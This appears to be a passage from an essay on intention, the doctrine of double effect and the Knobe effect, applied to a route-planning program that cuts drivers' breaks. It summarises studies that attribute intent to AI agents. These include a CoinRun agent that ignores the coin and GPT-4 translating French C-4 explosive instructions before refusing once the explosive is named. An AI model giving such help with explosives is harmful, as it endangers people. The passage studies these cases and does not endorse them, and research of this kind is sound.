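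The 2024 paper applies this version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent had not intended to get the coin, but that another agent, trained with coins in many different places, had, because it changed course. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin was not enough of a reason by itself, because checking every combination of outcomes was impractical. A delivery firm could use the same method on a program trained on old routes, by testing it on routes where keeping the vans moving does not get the parcels there any sooner.

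The paper also describes tests on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get medical help.

In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model steered the user to "monkey" first, then to "banana". Under the definition, it intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

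The most instructive test seemed to give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it was in Louis's position. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the definition's result might be right.

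The example shows how hard it is to guarantee an outcome to a language model without changing anything else. The tester gives the guarantee by adding words to the prompt, and the model may react to the words themselves. The same worry applies to the ambulance and banana examples, though the explanation in terms of aims is more natural there. The paper illustrates each point with sample conversations but does not report how often the model behaved this way, so the results are better evidence that the method can be used than that GPT-4 had any particular intention.

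### Scoring the behaviour instead

A rival method does not use the agent's preferences or beliefs. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) take an event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and calculate the highest and lowest probabilities the agent could have given it. The difference between the two is the *scope of agency*. The *intention quotient* measures where the agent's behaviour falls in that range, from 0 if it made the event as unlikely as possible to 1 if it made it as likely as possible. A high quotient and a large scope together count as evidence of intentional behaviour.

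This doesn't separate means from side effects. The drivers are certain to skip their breaks under Plan 4 and certain not to under Plan 1, so the skipped breaks have a quotient of 1 and the largest possible scope. If the school street always endangers children and the main roads never do, the danger gets the same scores.

The method can tell them apart by varying the scenario. If the school moved to the main road, the program would still take the quick street, and the quotient for danger would fall to 0. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate such scenarios only when the first scores are inconclusive, and here those scores would look conclusive. Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, uses the same two measures to analyse harm after it has happened.

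*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) returns to the definition by Ward and colleagues but applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm is built as it is. The developers built the program to find quick routes for any firm that wanted them, so by this standard the skipped breaks are probably unintended, even though the program intends them when it chooses Plan 4.

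### What the tests take for granted

To test the manager, somebody has to write down what the manager believed on the day, which is usually what is in dispute. If the manager says "I never thought about the breaks" and the drivers say that this is impossible, each side can build a model that supports its own story and use the definition to reach the verdict it wanted. The behavioural version is little help with a person, because nobody can return the manager to Monday, guarantee that the breaks will be skipped, and see whether the manager still runs the program.

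Programs are easier to rerun, but calling what the tests find "intention" is an assumption. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts when an outcome is fixed. By that definition, a thermostat would seem to intend a warm room, because it switches the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. They reply that the label becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of an agent that maximises utility, though it is unclear to them how well language models fit it. Ashton argues that intent does not require a human brain, and gives the example of crows that make hooks to catch grubs. Neither argument shows whether a program has aims of its own, but an engineer who wants to know why it cut the breaks can use the test without settling that question.

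A stricter account of intention would exclude the route-planning program anyway. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Bratman in defining intent as choice with commitment. The program passes the first part of Bratman's test, because it works out how to shorten delivery times, but it does not track whether it is succeeding. Its work ends once it has sent Plan 4 to the drivers' phones, so it does nothing if a driver then stops for twenty minutes.

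## The doctrine of double effect when a program picks the means

By Ward and colleagues' definition, a manager who expects Plan 4 in full intends the skipped breaks but not the danger to the children. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known reason for thinking this difference matters morally. It was devised for people who make their own plans, and it is harder to apply when a program makes the plan.

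### The conditions

The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who asked whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had said no. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights back may intend to save their own life without intending the attacker's death. Using more force than the defence requires would still be wrong.

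Later Catholic writers turned this idea into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by Joseph Mangan (1949), which concerns a person who foresees that an action will have both a good effect and a bad one. The person may go ahead if:

1. the action is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
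4. there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that anyone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further and argues that people must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small.

The traditional Catholic version of the doctrine forbids killing an innocent person as a means, whatever the benefit. Many secular defenders hold only that harming someone as a means needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect. This weaker version fits the delivery firm's case better, since missing a rest break is a much less serious harm than death.

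Suppose the manager foresees everything in Plan 4. The danger to the children meets conditions 2 and 3, but delivering parcels six minutes sooner is hardly a grave reason for it. Saving six minutes might be a grave reason if the vans were carrying blood to hospitals. The skipped breaks fail condition 3 whatever the vans are carrying. On the weaker version, the manager could still justify them if the need for blood were great enough, but that need would have to be greater than the need that would justify an equally bad side effect.

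### The two bombers

Defenders of the doctrine usually rely on pairs of cases like Bratman's Terror Bomber, who kills children to make the enemy surrender, and Strategic Bomber, who foresees such deaths but does not intend them. Many people think Strategic Bomber may act permissibly and Terror Bomber does not, even if the same number of children are certain to die. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains why this contrast matters so much. Modern wars almost always kill innocent civilians, so anyone who is not a pacifist has to allow some of these killings. Non-pacifists who condemn terrorism then need to say how it differs, and they usually answer that terrorists intend the deaths.

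The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objects that such pairs are unfair tests because the cases differ in more than intention, and he prefers pairs in which everything else is the same. In one of his own pairs, a person with a just cause throws a grenade in front of a pedestrian, either intending the pedestrian to die or merely foreseeing it. Steinhoff finds the two equally hard to justify. He draws the same lesson from two arson cases. Alan is paid to burn down a house and knows that someone inside will die, while Bobby is paid to kill that person by burning down the house. Both regret the death but care more about the money.

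Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, agrees that Alan is as culpable as Bobby, but points out that the doctrine never excused all side effects and that Alan has no proportionate reason for causing a death. She sees a difference between the grenade cases. If others don't, she suspects it is because Steinhoff never says what the just cause is or why the thrower cannot warn the pedestrian first.

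Her reply about the arson cases is convincing, but it limits what the doctrine can explain, because intention makes a difference only when the good effect is important enough to justify the harm as a side effect. The delivery example doesn't isolate the effect of intention, since the skipped breaks and the danger to the children also differ in who might be hurt and how badly. Someone who finds one worse than the other may be reacting to those differences rather than to intention.

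### The closeness problem

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber doesn't need anyone to die. If the civilians hid in deep shelters and the enemy government believed they were dead until it surrendered, the plan would work just as well. So Terror Bomber could say that he intended the civilians only to seem dead, and that their actual deaths were a side effect.

Philippa Foot gave an example that makes this kind of excuse look ridiculous. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. They blow him up with dynamite and then explain that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. The delivery manager could similarly claim to have needed the vans to keep moving, but never to have needed anyone to be tired.

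A natural response is that some harms are so close to what a person intends that they count as intended too. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) opens with a Talmudic saying that you cannot cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. But it is hard to say how close is close enough. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that this person may intend only to stop the attacker, not to kill. Yet killing the attacker seems as close to stopping him as killing the civilians is to making them seem dead. A rule strict enough to forbid Terror Bomber's act may therefore also forbid the self-defence that Aquinas wanted to allow.

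Moschella accepts a narrow view of what people intend. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast, not to die. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley doesn't intend his death either, but acts wrongly because it is unfair to force him into that role. That reasoning would let the drivers complain of unfairness without showing that anyone intended them to be tired. But she counts Terror Bomber's killings as intended, and it is hard to see why her reasoning about the man on the bridge wouldn't also apply to the civilians.

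Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness by asking whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something in order to get a benefit from their involvement. If so, and the victims are harmed as a result, he calls it *direct agency*. It is *indirect agency* if the person intends nothing of this kind for the victims, or if what the person intends for them does not contribute to the harm. Direct agency needs a stronger justification. Terror Bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit the civilians, so his is direct agency whether or not he needs them dead.

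This also answers the manager who claims to have needed only for the vans to keep moving. A manager who knows how Plan 4 works keeps the drivers at the wheel through their breaks to save eight minutes, which tires them. The children play no part in saving time, so the manager's agency towards them is indirect. Quinn's roughly Kantian rationale also fits the case well. He thinks direct agency is worse because it treats the victims as available for one's purposes. Drivers are available for the firm's purposes during much of the working day, but not during their rest breaks.

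Quinn's definition covers some acts that few people would object to. A jury summons, for example, deliberately involves someone in something that restricts their liberty. Quinn therefore limits his principle to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention behind them. McMahan replies that this limit excludes cases the principle should cover. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping for the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill his uncle. The request violates no right, yet it seems much worse than the same request from someone who just wants the windows shut.

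Fischer and colleagues raise an objection to Quinn's definition of direct agency that matters more for delegation. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam there, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story about some music. A drunken driver kills Sam on the way. Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived and deliberately involved him in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result. On Quinn's definition, this is direct agency in causing the death, even though Jack had no idea Sam would be harmed.

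A manager who never considered the breaks is in much the same position. To cut delivery times, the manager deliberately sends the drivers out on whatever routes the program returns, and the drivers end up exhausted. Read literally, Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency, the same category as ordering drivers to work through their breaks. Fischer and colleagues then consider a version that requires the person to foresee the harm. That change seems sensible, and it removes the unforeseen cases from the category.

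### Whose plan counts

Condition 3 forbids using the bad effect as a means, but doesn't specify whose understanding of the means counts. This rarely matters when people plan for themselves, but it can matter a great deal when a program does the planning. Suppose a colleague tells the manager that the new plans leave out the drivers' breaks. The manager assumes that the program cannot schedule breaks and that the faster times come from better roads. The manager therefore sees the lost breaks as a side effect, although the program's plan uses them as a means of saving eight minutes.

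One answer is that the manager's reasoning determines whether a harm counts as a means. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, supports this with a variation on Strategic Bomber. A pilot bombs a munitions depot to shorten the war, knowing that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. If a means is whatever actually produces the good effect, the deaths were the means and the bombing was wrong, though it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. Roughley finds this absurd and concludes that only what the agent takes to be a means should count. Moschella's account of intention also supports this answer, since it includes only the steps that people take to be necessary in their own plans.

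The skipped breaks are then a side effect for this manager. This result is uncomfortable because a manager who understands the program less well faces an easier test.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon would say that the manager's aim is irrelevant to whether the manager may release the plan. Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital, and thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to criticise how someone decided. If someone promises to sell you his house and then sells it to a higher bidder, his greed is a fault in how he decided, but the sale is wrong because he promised. Similarly, a manager deciding whether to release Plan 4 should think about the drivers, the children and the other plans available.

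Scanlon still has to explain why Terror Bomber acts wrongly. He appeals to a principle of war that permits deadly force only where it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and only if the harm to civilians is proportionate and as small as possible. Moschella replies that this assumes, without explaining why, that killing civilians to end a war quickly does not count as a military advantage. She thinks intention provides the reason.

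Moschella also offers a pair of cases that differ only in intention. A bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a politician whose policies the bystander considers harmful. In the first case, the bystander intends only to save the five. In the second, the bystander also intends to kill the politician to end the policies. Moschella thinks that only the second bystander acts wrongly, and that the difference would matter to the politician's widower. It probably would, but Scanlon can accept that, because the widower may be judging how the bystander decided. And if it is wrong for the second bystander to divert the trolley, then the five must die because the bystander has a bad motive, which seems unfair to them.

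If Thomson and Scanlon are right, we don't need to settle what counts as a means before deciding whether the manager may release Plan 4. We would still need to know what the manager could have learned about the plan, because nobody can take account of a danger they couldn't have known about.

A second answer is that it depends on the program's plan. Managers could then no longer benefit from not understanding their software. But the same outcome can play different roles in different plans. *Gamification, Side Effects, and Praise and Blame for Outcomes* (Nyholm, 2024) discusses apps and websites designed to produce results that their users are not aiming at. Nyholm uses a running app that ranks him against his wife and father-in-law. They run more because they enjoy the competition. They also think of the company behind the app when they need new shoes, which is a side effect for them but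 was presumably the company's aim.

Nyholm worries that companies could use this arrangement to blame users for any bad effects, since the users are the ones who act and people are mainly responsible for the effects of their own actions. His solution is to describe the company's aim more fully, as leading people to act in ways that have these side effects, and to hold the company fully responsible for that.

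Nyholm also mentions that Disneyland ranked staff on a leaderboard that some of them called an "electronic whip". Suppose the delivery firm did the same, and drivers began skipping their breaks to move up the rankings. If the manager had set up the leaderboard with this in mind, Nyholm's solution would apply, and the manager would be aiming to get drivers to skip their breaks. But the solution doesn't help with the manager who thinks the program cannot schedule breaks. This manager isn't leading anyone to do anything about breaks, so has no such wider aim. Judging the manager by the program's plan would attribute to them a reason they never had, which is what made the depot bomber case absurd.

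The third answer is that the manager must find out how the missing breaks contribute to the plan before approving it. I think this is the best of the three, and it follows from the doctrine. Anyone who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so, and the manager can only find out whether this is possible by running the search again with the breaks protected, which gives Plan 2.

The extra eight minutes are not enough to show that the missing breaks are a means, because ruling out any danger to the children adds six minutes even though that danger is only a side effect. The manager also has to ask whether the plan would still save time if the harm disappeared and nothing else changed. The school street would be just as fast if it were empty. But a van stands still while its driver takes a break, so the eight minutes must come from the missing breaks. A manager who learns this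 and still chooses Plan 4 over Plan 2 does so for those eight minutes, which makes the skipped breaks a means in the manager's own plan as well.

So a manager who follows the doctrine cannot treat the breaks as a side effect for long. A manager who avoids asking in order to keep that excuse is wilfully ignorant, which is a separate wrong. The requirement to ask is also fairly light, because it applies only to harms the manager already knows about and doesn't require anyone to understand every step of the search. But if plans go straight to the drivers' phones, the manager has to ask before switching the system on, because there will be no later chance to approve them.

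### Harms that nobody weighed

So far the manager has known that the drivers would lose their breaks. A manager who never considered the danger to the children might say afterwards that it was "only a side effect". This is true, but it is no defence under the doctrine. Mangan's conditions apply to someone who foresees a bad effect and has a grave enough reason for permitting it. This manager had no reason for permitting the danger because they never considered whether to permit it.

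The bioethicist Peter Cataldo reports that the Catholic tradition recognises five factors in judging proportion, including how bad the effect is, how certain it is and how closely it depends on the act. People cannot assess any of these factors for a harm they have not thought of.

The manager could say instead that they did not know. Roughley accepts that ignorance can reduce responsibility if the person is not at fault for being ignorant. But this is an excuse for having done harm, whereas the doctrine is about when doing harm is permissible. A manager who never thought of the danger did not intend it, but also cannot claim to have weighed it and found it acceptable.

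The manager could, to some extent, weigh unforeseen harms in advance as a group, just as a surgeon can weigh the risk of infection without knowing which bacterium might cause it. A manager who looked at past accidents, estimated the extra risk that faster routes pose to pedestrians and decided that it was worth taking has weighed a risk that includes harm to children near schools. But a manager who accepts whatever the program comes up with has set no limit on how bad the harm may be, and it is hard to see how any benefit could be proportionate to unlimited harm.

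Moschella thinks proportion is usually a question of fairness. Her test for bombing a military target is whether we would still bomb it if our own soldiers were prisoners next door. The manager could apply this test to the school street by imagining their own child at the school, but only after learning that the school is there.

### Putting a price on the breaks

The manager can also account for a harm in advance by adding a penalty to the objective. The program then minimises average delivery time, with a fixed number of minutes added if the drivers skip their breaks. The table gives the scores for penalties of five and ten minutes, with the winning score in bold.

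| | No penalty | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1:** main roads, breaks kept | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **Plan 2:** school street, breaks kept | 49 | 49 | **49** |
| **Plan 3:** main roads, breaks skipped | 47 | 52 | 57 |
| **Plan 4:** school street, breaks skipped | **41** | **46** | 51 |

With a penalty of five, Plan 4 still wins. Its score rises to 46, although the deliveries still average 41 minutes. With a penalty of ten, Plan 2 wins and the drivers get their breaks. The change comes at eight minutes, the time saved by skipping the breaks, and any smaller penalty has no effect on the drivers. The ten-minute penalty doesn't help the children, because Plan 2 uses the school street. To get Plan 1, the manager would also have to add a penalty of more than six minutes for using that street.

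Moschella would probably deny that setting a penalty is the weighing the doctrine requires, because she thinks that health, knowledge, friendship and other basic goods have no common unit of value. On her view, a driver's rest can't be valued in minutes, and the manager should ask whether it is fair to take it away. A supporter of penalties could reply that a program needs some number and that the manager can choose one that gives fair results. But then the manager has to work out what is fair first, and check that the number achieves it.

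A penalty of five on skipped breaks shows that the manager had thought about them, so they are no longer unforeseen. It doesn't show that the manager accepted them, because two managers could type the same number for different reasons. One might accept skipped breaks if they save more than five minutes. The other might want to prevent them, and choose five in the mistaken belief that skipping breaks saves only two or three minutes.

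A manager who could have forbidden skipped breaks outright but chose a penalty instead was presumably willing to give up the breaks for a large enough saving. If the software allowed only penalties, the choice is much weaker evidence of this. The manager's response to Plan 4 is also good evidence, since a manager who was trying to protect the breaks should be surprised by it and raise the penalty.

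Even the manager who accepted the skipped breaks may not have intended them. Roughley describes a woman called Gill who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She does more than foresee the hangover, because she chooses the drinking and the risk together, but she isn't aiming at a hangover. In Roughley's terms, Gill intends a package, aims at the part that gives her a reason to choose it, and merely accepts the rest.

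Bratman denies that people in this position intend the package, because Strategic Bomber would gladly spare the children if he could. Roughley replies that Strategic Bomber does intend the package, but only because he thinks its parts are inseparable, and would give up that intention if they could be separated. The disagreement makes little difference to the manager, because both agree that a person can choose a package without aiming at everything in it.

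The aim of the manager with the five-minute penalty depends on what they know about the breaks. If they think the breaks just happen to be missing from the fastest plan, they accept the loss, as Gill accepts the hangover. If they know that skipping the breaks saves eight minutes and consider that worth the five-minute penalty, they are using the skipped breaks as a means. The penalty makes them reluctant to use that means, as a surgeon may be reluctant to amputate.

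Roughley thinks that people attach too much importance to this distinction. Defenders of double effect often treat two claims as one: that accepted harms are more often permissible than intended ones, and that people are less responsible for them. Roughley separates these claims and rejects both. He argues that responsibility depends on control, and that people have more control over an outcome the more likely they think their action is to produce it, whatever they are aiming at. We tend to excuse accepted harms because people are often less sure that the harms will happen. If two managers are equally certain that the drivers will lose their breaks, on Roughley's view they are equally responsible, even if one is aiming at that outcome and the other only accepts it.

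Scanlon objects that the claim about permissibility seems to make an action permissible because the person believes it is justified. The depot bomber accepts the children's deaths because he thinks that ending the war justifies them. But whether the bombing is permissible depends on whether ending the war does justify them, and his belief adds nothing. A defender such as Moschella can reply that the doctrine requires a reason that really is proportionate, not just the bomber's belief in one, and that it also forbids using the deaths as a means. This reply seems fair, although she still has to persuade Scanlon that the second requirement concerns the act and not the person.

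Roughley thinks attitudes matter when we judge people, but accepting a harm isn't always a better attitude than intending it. A bomber who kills civilians as a means may have agonised over it, while one who kills them as a side effect may not care, or may even enjoy it. Similarly, a manager who cuts the drivers' breaks for one day to get blood to a hospital, and apologises to them, intends that loss. A manager who expects the program to cut breaks every day, and never bothers to add a penalty for it, may only accept the loss. The drivers would have good reason to prefer working for the first manager.

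## How people judge side effects

Under most of the philosophical tests, a manager who foresees the danger to the children but has no use for it does not intend it. In experiments, however, most people outside philosophy say that someone who knowingly causes a harmful side effect causes it intentionally, but that a helpful side effect is not intentional. This difference is called the *side-effect effect*, or *Knobe effect*, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe.

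### The chairman

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story to find out how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally". In one version, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and adds that he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

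Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top, knowing the move will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire. Of the people who read this version, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When the order instead took the soldiers out of the line of fire, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise.

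In earlier work with the psychologist Bertram Malle, Knobe had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the person who caused it was trying to bring it about. He later thought this conclusion was too hasty. Alfred Mele, who had argued that side effects are never intentional, withdrew the claim in response to an early version of the paper.

The chairman's story involves delegation, since other people designed the programme and he only approved it. He is much like a delivery manager who receives Plan 4 with a note saying that it will endanger children, and sends the plan out anyway. But a route-planning program is unlikely to attach such a note, and the manager may never say anything as callous as "I don't care at all". The story also concerns a side effect, so it is relevant to the danger to the children but not to the skipped breaks.

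### How well the finding has held up

The original study questioned only 78 people in a park, but later studies with far more participants have found the same thing. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications. One of them, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the harm and help versions, compared with 1.45 in the original.

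The best measurement for a whole population comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which tested a shortened version of the chairman story on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version, a gap of 83 percentage points (95% confidence interval 81 to 85). On a scale from 1 to 6, average blame was 5.2 and average praise was 2.4.

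The gap was about 11 points wider among people in managerial jobs than among otherwise similar people, so managers may not expect more lenient treatment from other managers. The gap was about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number they made, so the differences still need to be confirmed.

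In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote sixteen stories, eight about harm and eight about help, and gave each to a different group of 26 Iranian university students, 416 in all. None of the stories showed the asymmetry. Groups of 26 could easily miss a small difference, but one as large as Knobe's should have been visible.

The difference might lie in the people, although Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska (2021), in *The Problem of Intention and the Evaluative Properties of Effects*, list earlier studies that found the effect in Hindi, German and Polish, and among children. It might also lie in the stories. Waleszczyński and his colleagues argue that the answers depend on how the moral weight of the side effect compares with that of the main effect. In their own earlier experiments, people sometimes called even a good side effect intentional when the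 agent did not care about it. In the chairman's story, the main effect is only profit. People might answer differently about a van hurrying past the school if it carried blood for a hospital rather than parcels.

### Three explanations

In both versions, the chairman knows about the side effect but says he does not care about it and only wants the profit. Why do people answer so differently?

Knobe's explanation is that moral judgement helps to shape the concept of intentional action itself. He thinks people call a harm intentional partly because it is bad, whereas we might expect them to decide whether someone acted intentionally before deciding whether that person deserves blame.

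Others think that the concept of intentional action is morally neutral and that blame distorts how people apply it. On this view, people say the chairman acted intentionally because they want to condemn him. Nadelhoffer has defended a view of this kind, which implies that the usual answer to the harm story is a mistake. *The Dual Process model*, a study of intuitive and deliberate thinking, also treats that answer as illogical because the chairman did not intend the harm. But this reasoning assumes that nobody can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and Bratman's example of the player with two linked video games gives a reason to doubt that.

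In a third group of explanations, the two chairmen have different attitudes even though they use the same words. The chairman who doesn't care about harming the environment disregards a good reason to stop, while the one who doesn't care about helping it has no such reason to disregard. The philosopher Frank Hindriks emphasises the harming chairman's indifference to something he ought to care about. Richard Holton argues that the harming chairman intentionally violates a norm. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo also appeal to norms, but think these need not be moral.

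The evidence does not clearly favour any of the three views. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on moral judgement, reports that the effect extends beyond the word "intentionally". People are also more likely to say of the harming chairman than of the helping one that he *intended* the outcome, decided to bring it about, was in favour of it and even knew about it, although the vice-president tells both chairmen about the outcome equally plainly. This supports Knobe's view that moral judgement is pervasive, but it could also support the view that blame distorts people's answers. It fits poorly with Bratman's proposal to let responsibility influence what we call intentional but not what we say a person intended. That may still be a sensible way to use the words, but most people do not seem to use them that way.

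If blame distorts the answers, strong feelings might be the cause, but the studies conflict on this. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* reports behavioural and brain evidence that emotion leads people to call a harmful side effect intentional, while a different process, based on what is statistically normal, leads them to deny that a helpful one is intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain the influence of moral considerations on these judgements.

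Worse harm should presumably bring more blame, and so more distortion. Oda (2023), in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, varied how badly things turned out in the lieutenant's story and found that it made no difference to how intentional people thought the side effect was. Their judgments depended instead on whether the side effect the lieutenant knew about was good or bad. Oda suggests that people may be responding to different mental states in the two versions, which fits the third explanation best. The result is not decisive, since people may already be blaming the lieutenant about as much as they can in the milder version.

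Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect, because some people do not show it and its strength varies between groups. About one German in ten said that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, and a theory of why the rest said he did must also be consistent with the minority's answer.

### If nobody had told him

Suppose the vice-president had said only that the programme would increase profits, and the chairman had approved it and learned about the damage a year later. The chairman would then be like the manager who never considered any danger to children, and the three explanations lead to different predictions about what people would say.

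The third explanation gives the clearest prediction. A chairman who did not know of any harm has not shown indifference to it, so people should be no more likely to call harming intentional than helping. The exception would be a chairman who had said beforehand that he did not care what the programme damaged.

If blame distorts people's answers, those who blame him more should be more likely to say that he harmed the environment intentionally. People who think he should have asked about the environment may blame him for not asking, and some of them should then say the harm was intentional. Fewer should say so if he could not have found out. On this view, more people would say that a manager harmed a school intentionally if his map showed the school than if it did not, even if he had not thought about schools in either case.

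Knobe's explanation is less clear about a chairman who was not told of the harm, because the chairman and the lieutenant in his experiments were both told what would happen. In the more plausible version of the explanation, the badness of an effect matters only if the person foresaw it, so the uninformed chairman did not act intentionally. If a bad outcome were enough by itself, he would have acted intentionally despite his ignorance, but so would anyone who caused harm by accident, which is implausible.

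Waleszczyński and colleagues also hold that nobody intentionally causes an effect they did not foresee. In their example, a steersman who expects no danger leaves the wheel to play cards below deck, and his ship is wrecked. He intentionally neglected his duty but did not intentionally wreck the ship. The same could be true of a manager who chose not to check the routes. They acknowledge a rival view that people first decide who is responsible and then call the action intentional, even if the person who acted never anticipated the result.

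People may judge intent differently when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that participants at first rated a human's actions as more intentional when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed the descriptions of mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility, participants instead thought both humans and robots had acted more intentionally when the consequences were good. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt unless a story gives them reason not to.

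This favours the third explanation, because the outcomes were still good or bad but the effect no longer went in its usual direction. However, a story that doesn't mention what someone knew is not quite the same as one in which they didn't know, and the researchers changed the question as well as the stories.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied what the agent knew. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that he knows this and others that he doesn't. In some versions a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, while in others heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does. Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on how wrong people thought his action was, and whether anyone fell ill had only a small one. The result concerns only wrongness, and the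 story has no version with a helpful side effect, but it suggests that people would judge the chairman who wasn't told of the side effect much less harshly than Knobe's.

### Robots and boards in the chairman's place

Some of the 513 participants read about a human employee called Jarvis, some about a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., and some about a robot called Jarvis with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Stuart and Kneer found that participants judged the actions of all three about equally wrong and the agents about equally blameworthy. Participants were also about equally willing to attribute guilty states of mind, such as knowingly running a risk, to each.

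Participants who said the robot knew the groundwater would be polluted might have meant this only loosely, as people do when they say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. So Stuart and Kneer also offered them weaker descriptions, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information that the groundwater would be polluted". Participants did not switch to these when describing the robot.

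Yet participants blamed artificial agents *less* when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer find this surprising and call it the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when there are real victims, people are wary of blaming a robot because doing so might excuse the responsible humans. However, they asked only about Jarvis, so the experiment cannot show that participants blamed the farming company or anyone else instead.

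*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes an earlier experiment with stories based on real AI failures. When a story involved a moral violation, participants judged the AI's actions to be more wrong, but not those of the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

Whether the Knobe effect extends to machines seems to depend on how they look. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared a human, an android that closely resembled a person, and a humanoid robot with a roughly human form. They found the effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot. Existing explanations of the effect could not account for the android result. If the effect depends on human likeness, people should show little or no asymmetry when judging a route-planning program, which has no body. But the participants were judging the robot,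 so the study provides little evidence about how they would judge a person who had sent it.

Language models can also judge whether side effects are intentional. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a test in which several models rated the intentionality of side effects in 80 moral scenarios. Before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after it has learned from a large body of text, the models rated good and bad side effects almost alike. Fine-tuning strengthened the Knobe effect in every model. If a delivery firm asks a chatbot whether its manager intentionally endangered the children, the answer may therefore show the same effect as human judgments.

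Companies are a closer comparison for the delivery firm than robots are. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a board. In the harm version, 97% of readers agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally, while in the help version 21% agreed that it had helped intentionally.

To test whether people were just thinking of the individual board members, Michael and Szigeti wrote a version in which every member personally opposed the programme and tried to prevent it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed. In the harm version, 76% still said the board acted intentionally, compared with 23% in the help version. So people may say a company did something on purpose even when they know nobody on its board wanted it.

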